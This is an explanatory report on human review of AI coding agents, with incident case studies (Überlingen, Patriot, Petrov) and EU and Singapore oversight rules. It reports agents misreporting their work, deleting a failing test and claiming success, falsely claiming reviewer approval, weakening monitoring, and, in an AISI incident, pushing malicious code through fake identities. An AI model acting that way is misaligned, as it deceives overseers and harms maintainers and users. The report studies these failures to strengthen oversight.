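Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

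Harm scoring 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The rate was also lower in automatic mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so automatic mode would have done slightly worse overall. The same is true whenever the system flags automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If it flags automatic sessions less often than manual ones, the true gap is wider than the published one.

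Users also chose their own mode, since automatic mode was still optional at the time. Anyone who reviewed high-stakes production changes by hand, as Anthropic still recommends, would have used manual approval in the sessions where serious harm was most likely, which would make manual approval look dangerous. The bias could also run in the other direction, because people tend to give an agent longer tasks in automatic mode, so each session has more chances to go wrong. Random assignment would have evened out such differences, but Anthropic didn't use it.

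Even in a session with manual approval, nobody may have seen the harmful command, because the user might have allowed all Python programs months earlier. Automatic mode sets such broad rules aside, so part of the gap may come from old rules rather than inattentive reviewers.

Using a model as the grader could also lead to an undercount of the harm in automatic mode. If the grader shared the classifier's tendency to treat users as having consented, it would score some of the classifier's misses as actions the user asked for, and the total would leave out the harm from those actions.

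Model graders can also be too generous in general. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the logs supported 99 claims that agents had made about their work, then judged the same claims by hand. The model accepted 66 of the claims, while they accepted 36. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Anthropic's grader had a different task and may have done much better, but Anthropic's announcement includes no comparison with human graders.

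Nor can any grader find harm that surfaces only after the session ends, as the loss of `invoices_old` probably would.

The experiment with planted commands is better evidence than the flagged sessions that the classifier catches more than people do, because people and the classifier judged the same commands there. The flagged sessions make it less likely that automatic mode does much worse in real use, but they don't show that switching to it would cut serious harm by more than half.

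### How far to trust the agent's own account

A reviewer who can't read the whole log usually relies on the agent's description of what it did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often that description was seriously misleading in 8,600 real sessions. Transluce, the AI research organisation where Zhang works, drew the sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents.

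The study looked for *overselling*, where an agent presents its work as more complete or better checked than it is, and *monitor evasion*, where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

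| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In one session, an agent deleted a failing test that it was supposed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Other agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not. False claims of approval are particularly harmful to human review because people have less reason to check work they believe has already been checked. The human reviewer should therefore get approvals from the system that recorded them, not from the agent that did the work.

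The figure of about 2% comes only from the public sessions. Across both collections, severe overselling occurred in about 1% of sessions. The two collections may have differed in their tasks, users and mix of models, so a company can't assume either rate applies to its own agents.

Smaller misstatements are far more common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Some of these errors matter little, such as when an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list now had fourteen. Others could badly mislead a reviewer. For example, one agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the healthy result came from the previous version of the software.

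The second error is hard to catch because part of the report was true. The agent had written a fix, and a health check had passed. Yang and colleagues found many cases like this, in which the edits were real and the tests passed but neither supported the agent's claim. When users did challenge a false claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity.

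Reports also omit a lot. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, an agent's closing report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of the omissions are probably harmless, since few people want a list of every file the agent opened. But reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reviewer can't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign.

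The more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. This weakens the case for relying on plan approval, because a user who studied the plan carefully may read a report that matches it and see no reason to open the log.

All three of these studies used SWE-chat, so they don't independently confirm one another. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a controlled test that asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. An agent that reports searching all of a company's code for `invoices_old` may have searched only part of it.

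A separate tool can compare the agent's report with the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the reports and the logs behind them, and found that its accuracy depended on its instructions. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that people had identified, and 79% of its warnings were correct. When given a procedure based on common types of misstatement, it caught 87%, and 91% of its warnings were correct. Even with the procedure, it could only detect claims that the log contradicts or fails to support.

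### Do experienced users supervise less?

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

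Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, saw less of a change, observing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The data are consistent with both descriptions. Some of the increase in interruptions may just replace refusals, because a user who has switched off approval prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

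The most experienced users used the agent unusually often. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the interruption rate doesn't show how often people catch dangerous actions.

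Fewer human interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help.

Human oversight appears to be less common on complex tasks. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so the true figures are probably lower.

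### When agents wait for people

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows that reviewers' attention can become scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and describes human attention as the bottleneck. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents had risen from 10% to 22%.

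Nobody at the company could read everything the agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. The estimates are 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, where the reading would take more than the 168 hours in a week. Reading it all would be pointless anyway, but somebody has to choose what to read, and agents give poor guidance. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. An approval queue should therefore ignore how urgent a request sounds.

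Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic, which also sells them. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some waiting agents have also finished their task and need a new instruction rather than an approval. An employer who treats all waiting as waste may push reviewers to approve faster even when the delay does little harm.

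Consulting a decision-support tool can add less delay when a request has to wait anyway. If the request to delete `invoices_old` will sit in a queue for twenty minutes, a separate tool can fetch the table's access records and backup status before the reviewer reaches it. The earlier arithmetic counted 1 for each minute of delay and effort. Here the check adds no delay, so only the reviewer's reading time counts. If reading the result takes two minutes, consulting the tool counts as 2 and saves up to 13.06 when the table has no backup.

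## Incident reports: decisions made in minutes or seconds

A reviewer has time for a separate check when a deletion request waits twenty minutes in a queue. But pilots, missile crews and duty officers have sometimes had less than a minute to accept or reject a machine's output. Investigators have reconstructed some of those decisions in detail.

### Überlingen: opposite orders in one cockpit

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, and all 71 people on the two planes died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air-accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minutes from cockpit recordings, radar and flight data.

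Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that works independently of air traffic control. It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic. If there is still a risk of collision, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the two devices coordinate so that the crews receive opposite instructions.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
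| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 35 | TCAS orders the Tupolev, which has just begun to descend, to climb, and orders the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out the order to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
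| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had little independent evidence to settle the conflict. They had seen the Boeing's lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height or path by eye on a dark night. The controller told them the other traffic was at 36,000 feet, which made descending seem right. He also told them the wrong direction to look for it, so the captain searched the wrong part of the sky.

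The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone. Once the Tupolev started descending, the Zurich controller thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

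According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller intervened too late and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS order. The BFU also blamed the rules. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, but it also called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS orders as recommendations. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup", which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller's instructions came first.

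The investigators believed the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. Nobody can test that, but it fits the laboratory evidence that people under a deadline tend to stay with the first answer they get.

### Deciding in advance which adviser wins

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots obey a TCAS order unless doing so would be too dangerous, even if they receive a contrary instruction before, during or after it. It sent the recommendation to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. ICAO now also gives TCAS priority, according to Code7700, a website for pilots.

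TCAS should take priority over controllers even if it isn't more accurate in general, because it issues an order only when the usual methods of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and the other crew is probably acting on the matching order. The Boeing's crew correctly descended, which would have helped to separate the aircraft if the Tupolev's crew had climbed. Because the Tupolev descended too, the Boeing's descent made a collision more likely. Pilots who decide case by case whether to follow TCAS or the controller therefore endanger the people who follow the procedure.

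A separate decision-support tool can create the same kind of conflict. For example, an agent's prompt may describe `invoices_old` as unused while the tool warns that somebody read it in March. If the company has no rule for handling such conflicts, the reviewer may follow whichever message appeared first or was repeated on the screen.

For a deletion, a sensible rule is to hold the command when the tool warns against it, until someone has examined the evidence behind the warning. Waiting is an easier choice here than it was for the Tupolev crew, because a table can usually be left alone for a day safely, but the crew could not safely keep flying straight. Reviewers should give less weight to the tool's clearance than to its warning, since false reassurance misled Bono's phishing analysts far more than false warnings did.

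Sometimes waiting is dangerous too, as when an agent asks to disconnect a server that an intruder may be using. The company then has to choose which adviser the engineer on duty should follow, and perhaps limit what the engineer may do without a second person. It should also check that its other instructions are consistent with that choice, because the Tupolev's manual contained the right rule but undermined it in the surrounding passages.

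The Zurich controller never learned of the order to climb, so he repeated his instruction to descend. The BFU recommended developing equipment that sends TCAS orders to controllers automatically. Likewise, when a decision-support tool flags an agent's command, everyone who can approve that command needs to know about the warning. Otherwise a colleague at another screen may approve the command just after the tool has flagged it.

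### Patriot: trained to trust the software

The Tupolev's crew died after rejecting a machine's correct instruction. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot missile system acted on incorrect classifications. Fox News reported that Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) identifies the British aircraft as a Royal Air Force Tornado.

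According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot battery's computers classify what its radar detects and display the results as icons. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two operators, one who identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, and another who fires the missile. So a person formally makes the decision, but mostly on the basis of the computer's classification.

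The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Department, examined these incidents. The system had misidentified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and another as a ballistic missile. The public summary doesn't give the number of seconds each crew had, and the full report is classified. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards its radar clearly can't wait long.

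Independent evidence should have come from a system that sends aircraft a coded signal that friendly ones are supposed to answer. This system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. When friendly aircraft often fail to reply, a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Other American systems had their own radar data, but the links for combining it were inadequate, and a battery could be "very much alone".

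The Defense Science Board also found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that training had taught crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. Suppose the software misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. There would be about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of the warnings would be wrong. At one flight in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, and 82% of the warnings would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show why a crew can't assume that a system whose warnings are reliable when missiles are common will be as reliable when almost all the aircraft are friendly.

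The same applies to a tool that checks deletions. A company might test it during a cleanup of abandoned databases, where "unused" is nearly always right, and then connect it to the live accounting system. Even if the tool's error rates stayed the same, many more of its "unused" labels would be wrong.

Distrusting the Patriot altogether would also have been dangerous. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success and recommended more control for operators, a fix for the identification system, and better awareness of what other air-defence systems could detect. The last two recommendations matter as much as the first, because an operator with more authority but no new information would still have to judge from the same icon.

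### Petrov: an attack that made no sense

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the bunker from which the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

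According to a press account held by the National Security Archive, the supposed impact was about 23 minutes away. Petrov had less time than that to decide, because his superiors would have needed some of it to respond.

His main reason was that the attack was too small. He expected any American strike to be massive, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had become operational only the year before.

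Petrov's argument works even if he considered an attack and a fault equally likely beforehand. Suppose one real attack in fifty would begin with just five missiles, and one fault in five would produce five false launches. The odds are then ten to one that the alarm is false. This conclusion depends on his beliefs about American plans. If the United States had chosen to start a war with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

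The later launch reports added less evidence than they seemed to, because whatever caused the satellite system's first error could also cause the rest, as it did here.

Ground-based radar provided an independent check on the satellites. Physics Today describes it as more reliable than the satellites but able to detect missiles only minutes later, and it showed nothing unusual. RFE/RL lists the lack of confirmation among Petrov's reasons for doubt. In the first minutes, though, an empty radar screen was very weak evidence of a false alarm, because real missiles would not have been in range yet. It became strong evidence only after they would have come into range.

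The warning didn't fit what Petrov knew about an attack, and it came from a new system he had reason to doubt. These were better grounds for his decision than what he called "a funny feeling in my gut", although people often tell the story as a victory for intuition. The feeling didn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition, because no officer had practised on real nuclear attacks and learned from the results.

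Accounts disagree about what Petrov did next. According to The Conversation and the account in the National Security Archive, he decided not to notify his superiors, which The Conversation describes as a breach of protocol. Chatham House says he reported the warnings to them as a false alarm. An article on armscontrol.ru suggests that the warnings may have gone to the Soviet General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account implies that its officers were calling him for more information. In that case, his superiors already knew about the alarm, and he gave them his assessment of it.

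It is also uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war, because Soviet leaders might not have launched their missiles on the satellite warning alone. Chatham House claims only that a different report could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system for a launch order. Somebody would still have had to give that order.

The false alarm, the five reported launches and Petrov's judgment are well established. The evidence for his reasons comes largely from interviews he gave after he knew he had been right, and he may have remembered his thinking as clearer than it was.

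### A refusal without a countdown

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off the model developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went beyond the task and submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

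Reuters (2026) found that a student outside the institute had spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent replied from two accounts, arguing in detail that the student was mistaken. The student began to wonder whether the accusation was unfair, but checked the suspicion with a separate chatbot and then stood by it.

The pressure in this incident came from what looked like two people agreeing, when both were the same agent. Nobody had only seconds to decide. The chatbot was outside the agent's workflow, which probably helped, although the same company had developed the chatbot and the model behind the agent. A member of the public also opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, which gave evidence that didn't depend on anyone's explanation.

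AISI credits human judgment and ordinary security practice with stopping the worst outcomes. It also warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and the outcome depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### From one case to a rate

Incident reports can show how a failure unfolds. They can include details that an approval rate doesn't capture, such as that a controller's repeated instruction ended an argument in a cockpit, or that a crew lacked the data to question an icon. But people write reports about events that went badly or nearly did, so a collection of them doesn't show how often such events happen.

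Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one per 20,500, but this isn't the rate at which crews accept wrong classifications. To calculate that rate, we would also need to know how often the system misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. Petrov's case has the opposite bias, because he is famous for being right. We can't tell from one correct refusal how well officers in general would distinguish false alarms from real attacks.

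AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't a rate for ordinary use, because the filters were off and a faulty prompt made some runs harder than intended. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

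Knowing how a case ended also distorts how people judge the decisions in it, because the outcome seems more predictable than it was. This is called *hindsight bias*. Readers of the Überlingen case know that the Boeing was descending too, so the Tupolev crew's decision to descend looks inexplicable. The crew didn't know this, and a controller, who normally had the best view of the traffic, had twice told them to descend.

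The Zurich controller's decision not to call his colleague back looks reckless for the same reason, but he made it before he knew that the telephones would fail. The BFU concluded that one controller could generally have handled those three aircraft safely.

Reconstructing what each person knew at each moment can limit this distortion. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) begins with a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller.

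After an agent's mistake, a company can test whether other reviewers would have caught it, if its software saves the approval screen exactly as the reviewer saw it. Suppose the reviewer approved deleting `invoices_old`, and the finance team lost its quarterly figures. The investigator could mix that request with twenty harmless ones and ask several colleagues who don't know the outcome which they would refuse. If most of them would approve it too, replacing the reviewer is unlikely to prevent the next loss, and the company should change what the screen shows.

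## What laws and official guidance ask of the reviewer

European law makes the companies that build and use certain AI systems partly responsible for what a reviewer can see and do. The main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI in some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants and asks a recruiter to approve the rejections would probably count as high-risk, while one that tidies a company's database probably would not.

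### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, a high-risk system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable the reviewer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the law itself calls automation bias
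- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can see that a rejection is wrong but needs a manager's permission to change it would lack the necessary authority.

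Requiring reviewers to be able to stay aware of automation bias is a modest measure compared with the problem. The doctors in Qazi's study had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with flawed advice. Authority to override is also of little use to a reviewer who hasn't noticed the mistake. Anthropic's testers could have refused every dangerous command they saw, but they approved 86% of them.

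A reviewer cannot press a stop button in time to prevent an action that takes less than a second, and cannot reverse the deletion of a table that has no backup. However, Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, and lets the provider build them into the system. The provider of a high-risk agent could therefore delay deletions for a day, so that the reviewer can reverse the decision before any data is lost.

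### When the duties begin

None of these duties applied in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

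Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months will have to work out whether a new model counts as a significant change.

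The same regulation weakened a broader duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding. The requirement to give reviewers of high-risk systems the necessary training remains.

### Two people for one match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in security camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

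How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. If each checker would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them. If the second checker always endorses the first one's answer, both will still confirm 30%. The EDPS distinguishes two people who judge in parallel, without knowing each other's answers, from a second person who reviews the first one's decision. Judging in parallel keeps either person from anchoring on the other's answer, although both may still misread the same blurry photograph.

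Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act, suggests that the procedure can be light. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may include the system's own user, so someone who has just seen the system report a match could be one of them. Automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks, and the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities don't need the second person where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do some of its worst damage in those fields.

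### When a person's decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a customer credit because of what the old invoices show could be such a decision, though deleting `invoices_old` isn't. A company might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal.

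A case about SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, makes that less likely to work. According to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT, a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score SCHUFA had supplied. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR permits such scoring only under certain conditions, according to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

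The court relied on the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court was also concerned that people would otherwise lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

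Human involvement therefore carries little weight if the machine's output determines the result in nearly every case. But the judgment doesn't specify a percentage, and a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous here as it is for Claude Code's permission prompts. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time.

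The same reasoning could apply to a decision-support tool. If a company adds a tool to check its agent's proposed credit refusals, and reviewers almost always follow the tool's score, that score might count as the automated decision. A tool that gives the reviewer evidence without a verdict is less likely to determine the outcome by itself, though no court has established this for agents. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

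### What effective oversight needs

The EDPS's 2025 briefing is more specific about working conditions, though it doesn't interpret the law. It takes four requirements from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. An ordinary approval prompt has a refuse button, which gives the reviewer a way to intervene. But the prompt for `invoices_old` doesn't provide the relevant information, since nothing on the screen shows who reads the table.

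Employers can easily remove a reviewer's freedom to overrule. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without a proper review.

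Reviewers may also identify too closely with the organisation's aims. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests first.

The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers enough time for the decision in question. For example, judging whether a photograph shows an offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving. The EDPS briefing gives no figures for either task.

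### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agents fits the `invoices_old` case more closely. According to Bengio and colleagues, it says organisations should define checkpoints that require human approval, especially before sensitive actions. The deletion would need approval under the framework's four triggers, even though the AI Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to it.

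The 2026 Singapore Consensus acknowledges that people can't approve every action. It recommends that organisations combine approvals with monitoring, batch reviews and AI-assisted oversight, choosing the combination according to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. They may relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

Reliability takes a long time to demonstrate when harm is rare. An agent whose requests are harmful 2% of the time has a 67% chance of making 20 harmless requests in a row (0.98<sup>20</sup>), and about a 5% chance of making 150. An organisation also has to measure reliability by what happened after the requests. If it counts approvals instead, the agent will be given more freedom even when its reviewer simply approves everything.

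Companies that make agents also want fewer approvals. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation on agent security, argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warned of approval fatigue in their responses. All three benefit commercially if their agents stop less often, but the evidence on declining attention supports their position.

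Microsoft's two criteria, uncertainty and impact, don't protect equally well. Escalating actions the agent is uncertain about could miss a mistake it makes confidently, while escalating high-impact actions would catch the deletion of `invoices_old` if somebody had classified that deletion as high-impact.

Attackers may also try to wear reviewers down. Bengio and colleagues report that draft guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and research by a Chinese standards committee both treat the exploitation of people's cognitive limits as a distinct risk with agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that cause approval fatigue or give reviewers harmless-looking summaries. Groups of agents add to reviewers' load. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists as a concern that oversight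 can become saturated faster than people can intervene.

### When to analyse, for how long and how independently

A reviewer looking for instructions on whether to answer now or check first will find few in these texts.

| Text | When should the reviewer seek analysis? | How much time do they need? | Must the analysis be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No rule | No minimum | Only for certain biometric matches, which two people must verify separately |
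| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | No rule | No minimum | No, but heavy reliance on a score can make the score the decision |
| EDPS briefing | No threshold | Enough for the decision, with no figure | Suggests that auditors consider whether reviewers should judge before seeing the output |
| Singapore's framework, as Bengio and colleagues describe it | Triggers for human approval, but none for further analysis | No figure | No rule for analysis |
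| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Oversight should match risk, reversibility and complexity | No figure | Describes separate monitoring agents as one company's approach |

The triggers determine which actions a person reviews, but they don't change what that person sees on the screen. Recital 73 goes slightly further. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, it calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that help people decide whether, when and how to intervene. A provider could meet this by showing whether a backup exists or by adding a general warning that deletion is permanent, but only the backup status would help the reviewer decide about `invoices_old`.

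Lawmakers have good reason not to set a minimum review time. A single number would be too long for checking a harmless edit and too short for checking an unfamiliar table, and a reviewer could let the required time pass without checking anything. But "enough time" is hard to enforce unless the organisation works out what a proper check involves and how long it takes. An employer who expects sixty answers an hour allows an average of one minute for each, even if they have promised reviewers enough time.

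The lack of a rule on independence matters more. Article 14 requires the reviewer to be able to interpret the system's output correctly, using interpretation tools where available. A clear explanation of why the agent considers the table unused could meet that requirement without revealing that the finance team reads the table.

Singapore's case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, already recommends separating the off switch from the agent by running it on a system that the agent can't tamper with. For analysis, the closest equivalent in Bengio and colleagues' report is IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which adds auxiliary agents that watch the main one so that people needn't rely on its own reports. That framework is a company's proposal, and watching an agent's behaviour isn't the same as fetching fresh facts about the table it proposes to delete.

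### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed policies that require human oversight and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing it, and shifts blame for the system's errors to that person.

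The EDPS cites Green and shares much of this concern. Its example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. The providers assumed doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. An organisation that expects reviewers to catch mistakes may also put less effort into testing the system beforehand.

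Green's objection is strongest where the system shouldn't be in use at all. The EDPS argues that organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment, since a reviewer can't fix an unsound method. The objection is weaker for an agent that is usually right but occasionally makes a serious mistake. If nobody reviewed the deletion of `invoices_old`, the command would run unless something else stopped it. Here the objection is a reason to add backups and separate checks, and to stop treating approval as proof that the action was safe.

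### Who answers for a bad approval

The AI Act places oversight duties on providers and deployers. An employee who approves a bad decision isn't the deployer, but a self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system and reviews its output could be. Whether an employee is personally liable depends on other law, such as national rules on employment and negligence.

Existing disputes mostly concern organisations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An American court allowed a claim that the software company Workday, as a supplier of AI screening, had acted as the employer's legal agent. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, alleges that the developer lacked adequate safeguards and monitoring. Blycha and colleagues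 also argue that published incidents make harm from AI agents foreseeable, which would make it harder for a company to excuse a lost database as a surprise.

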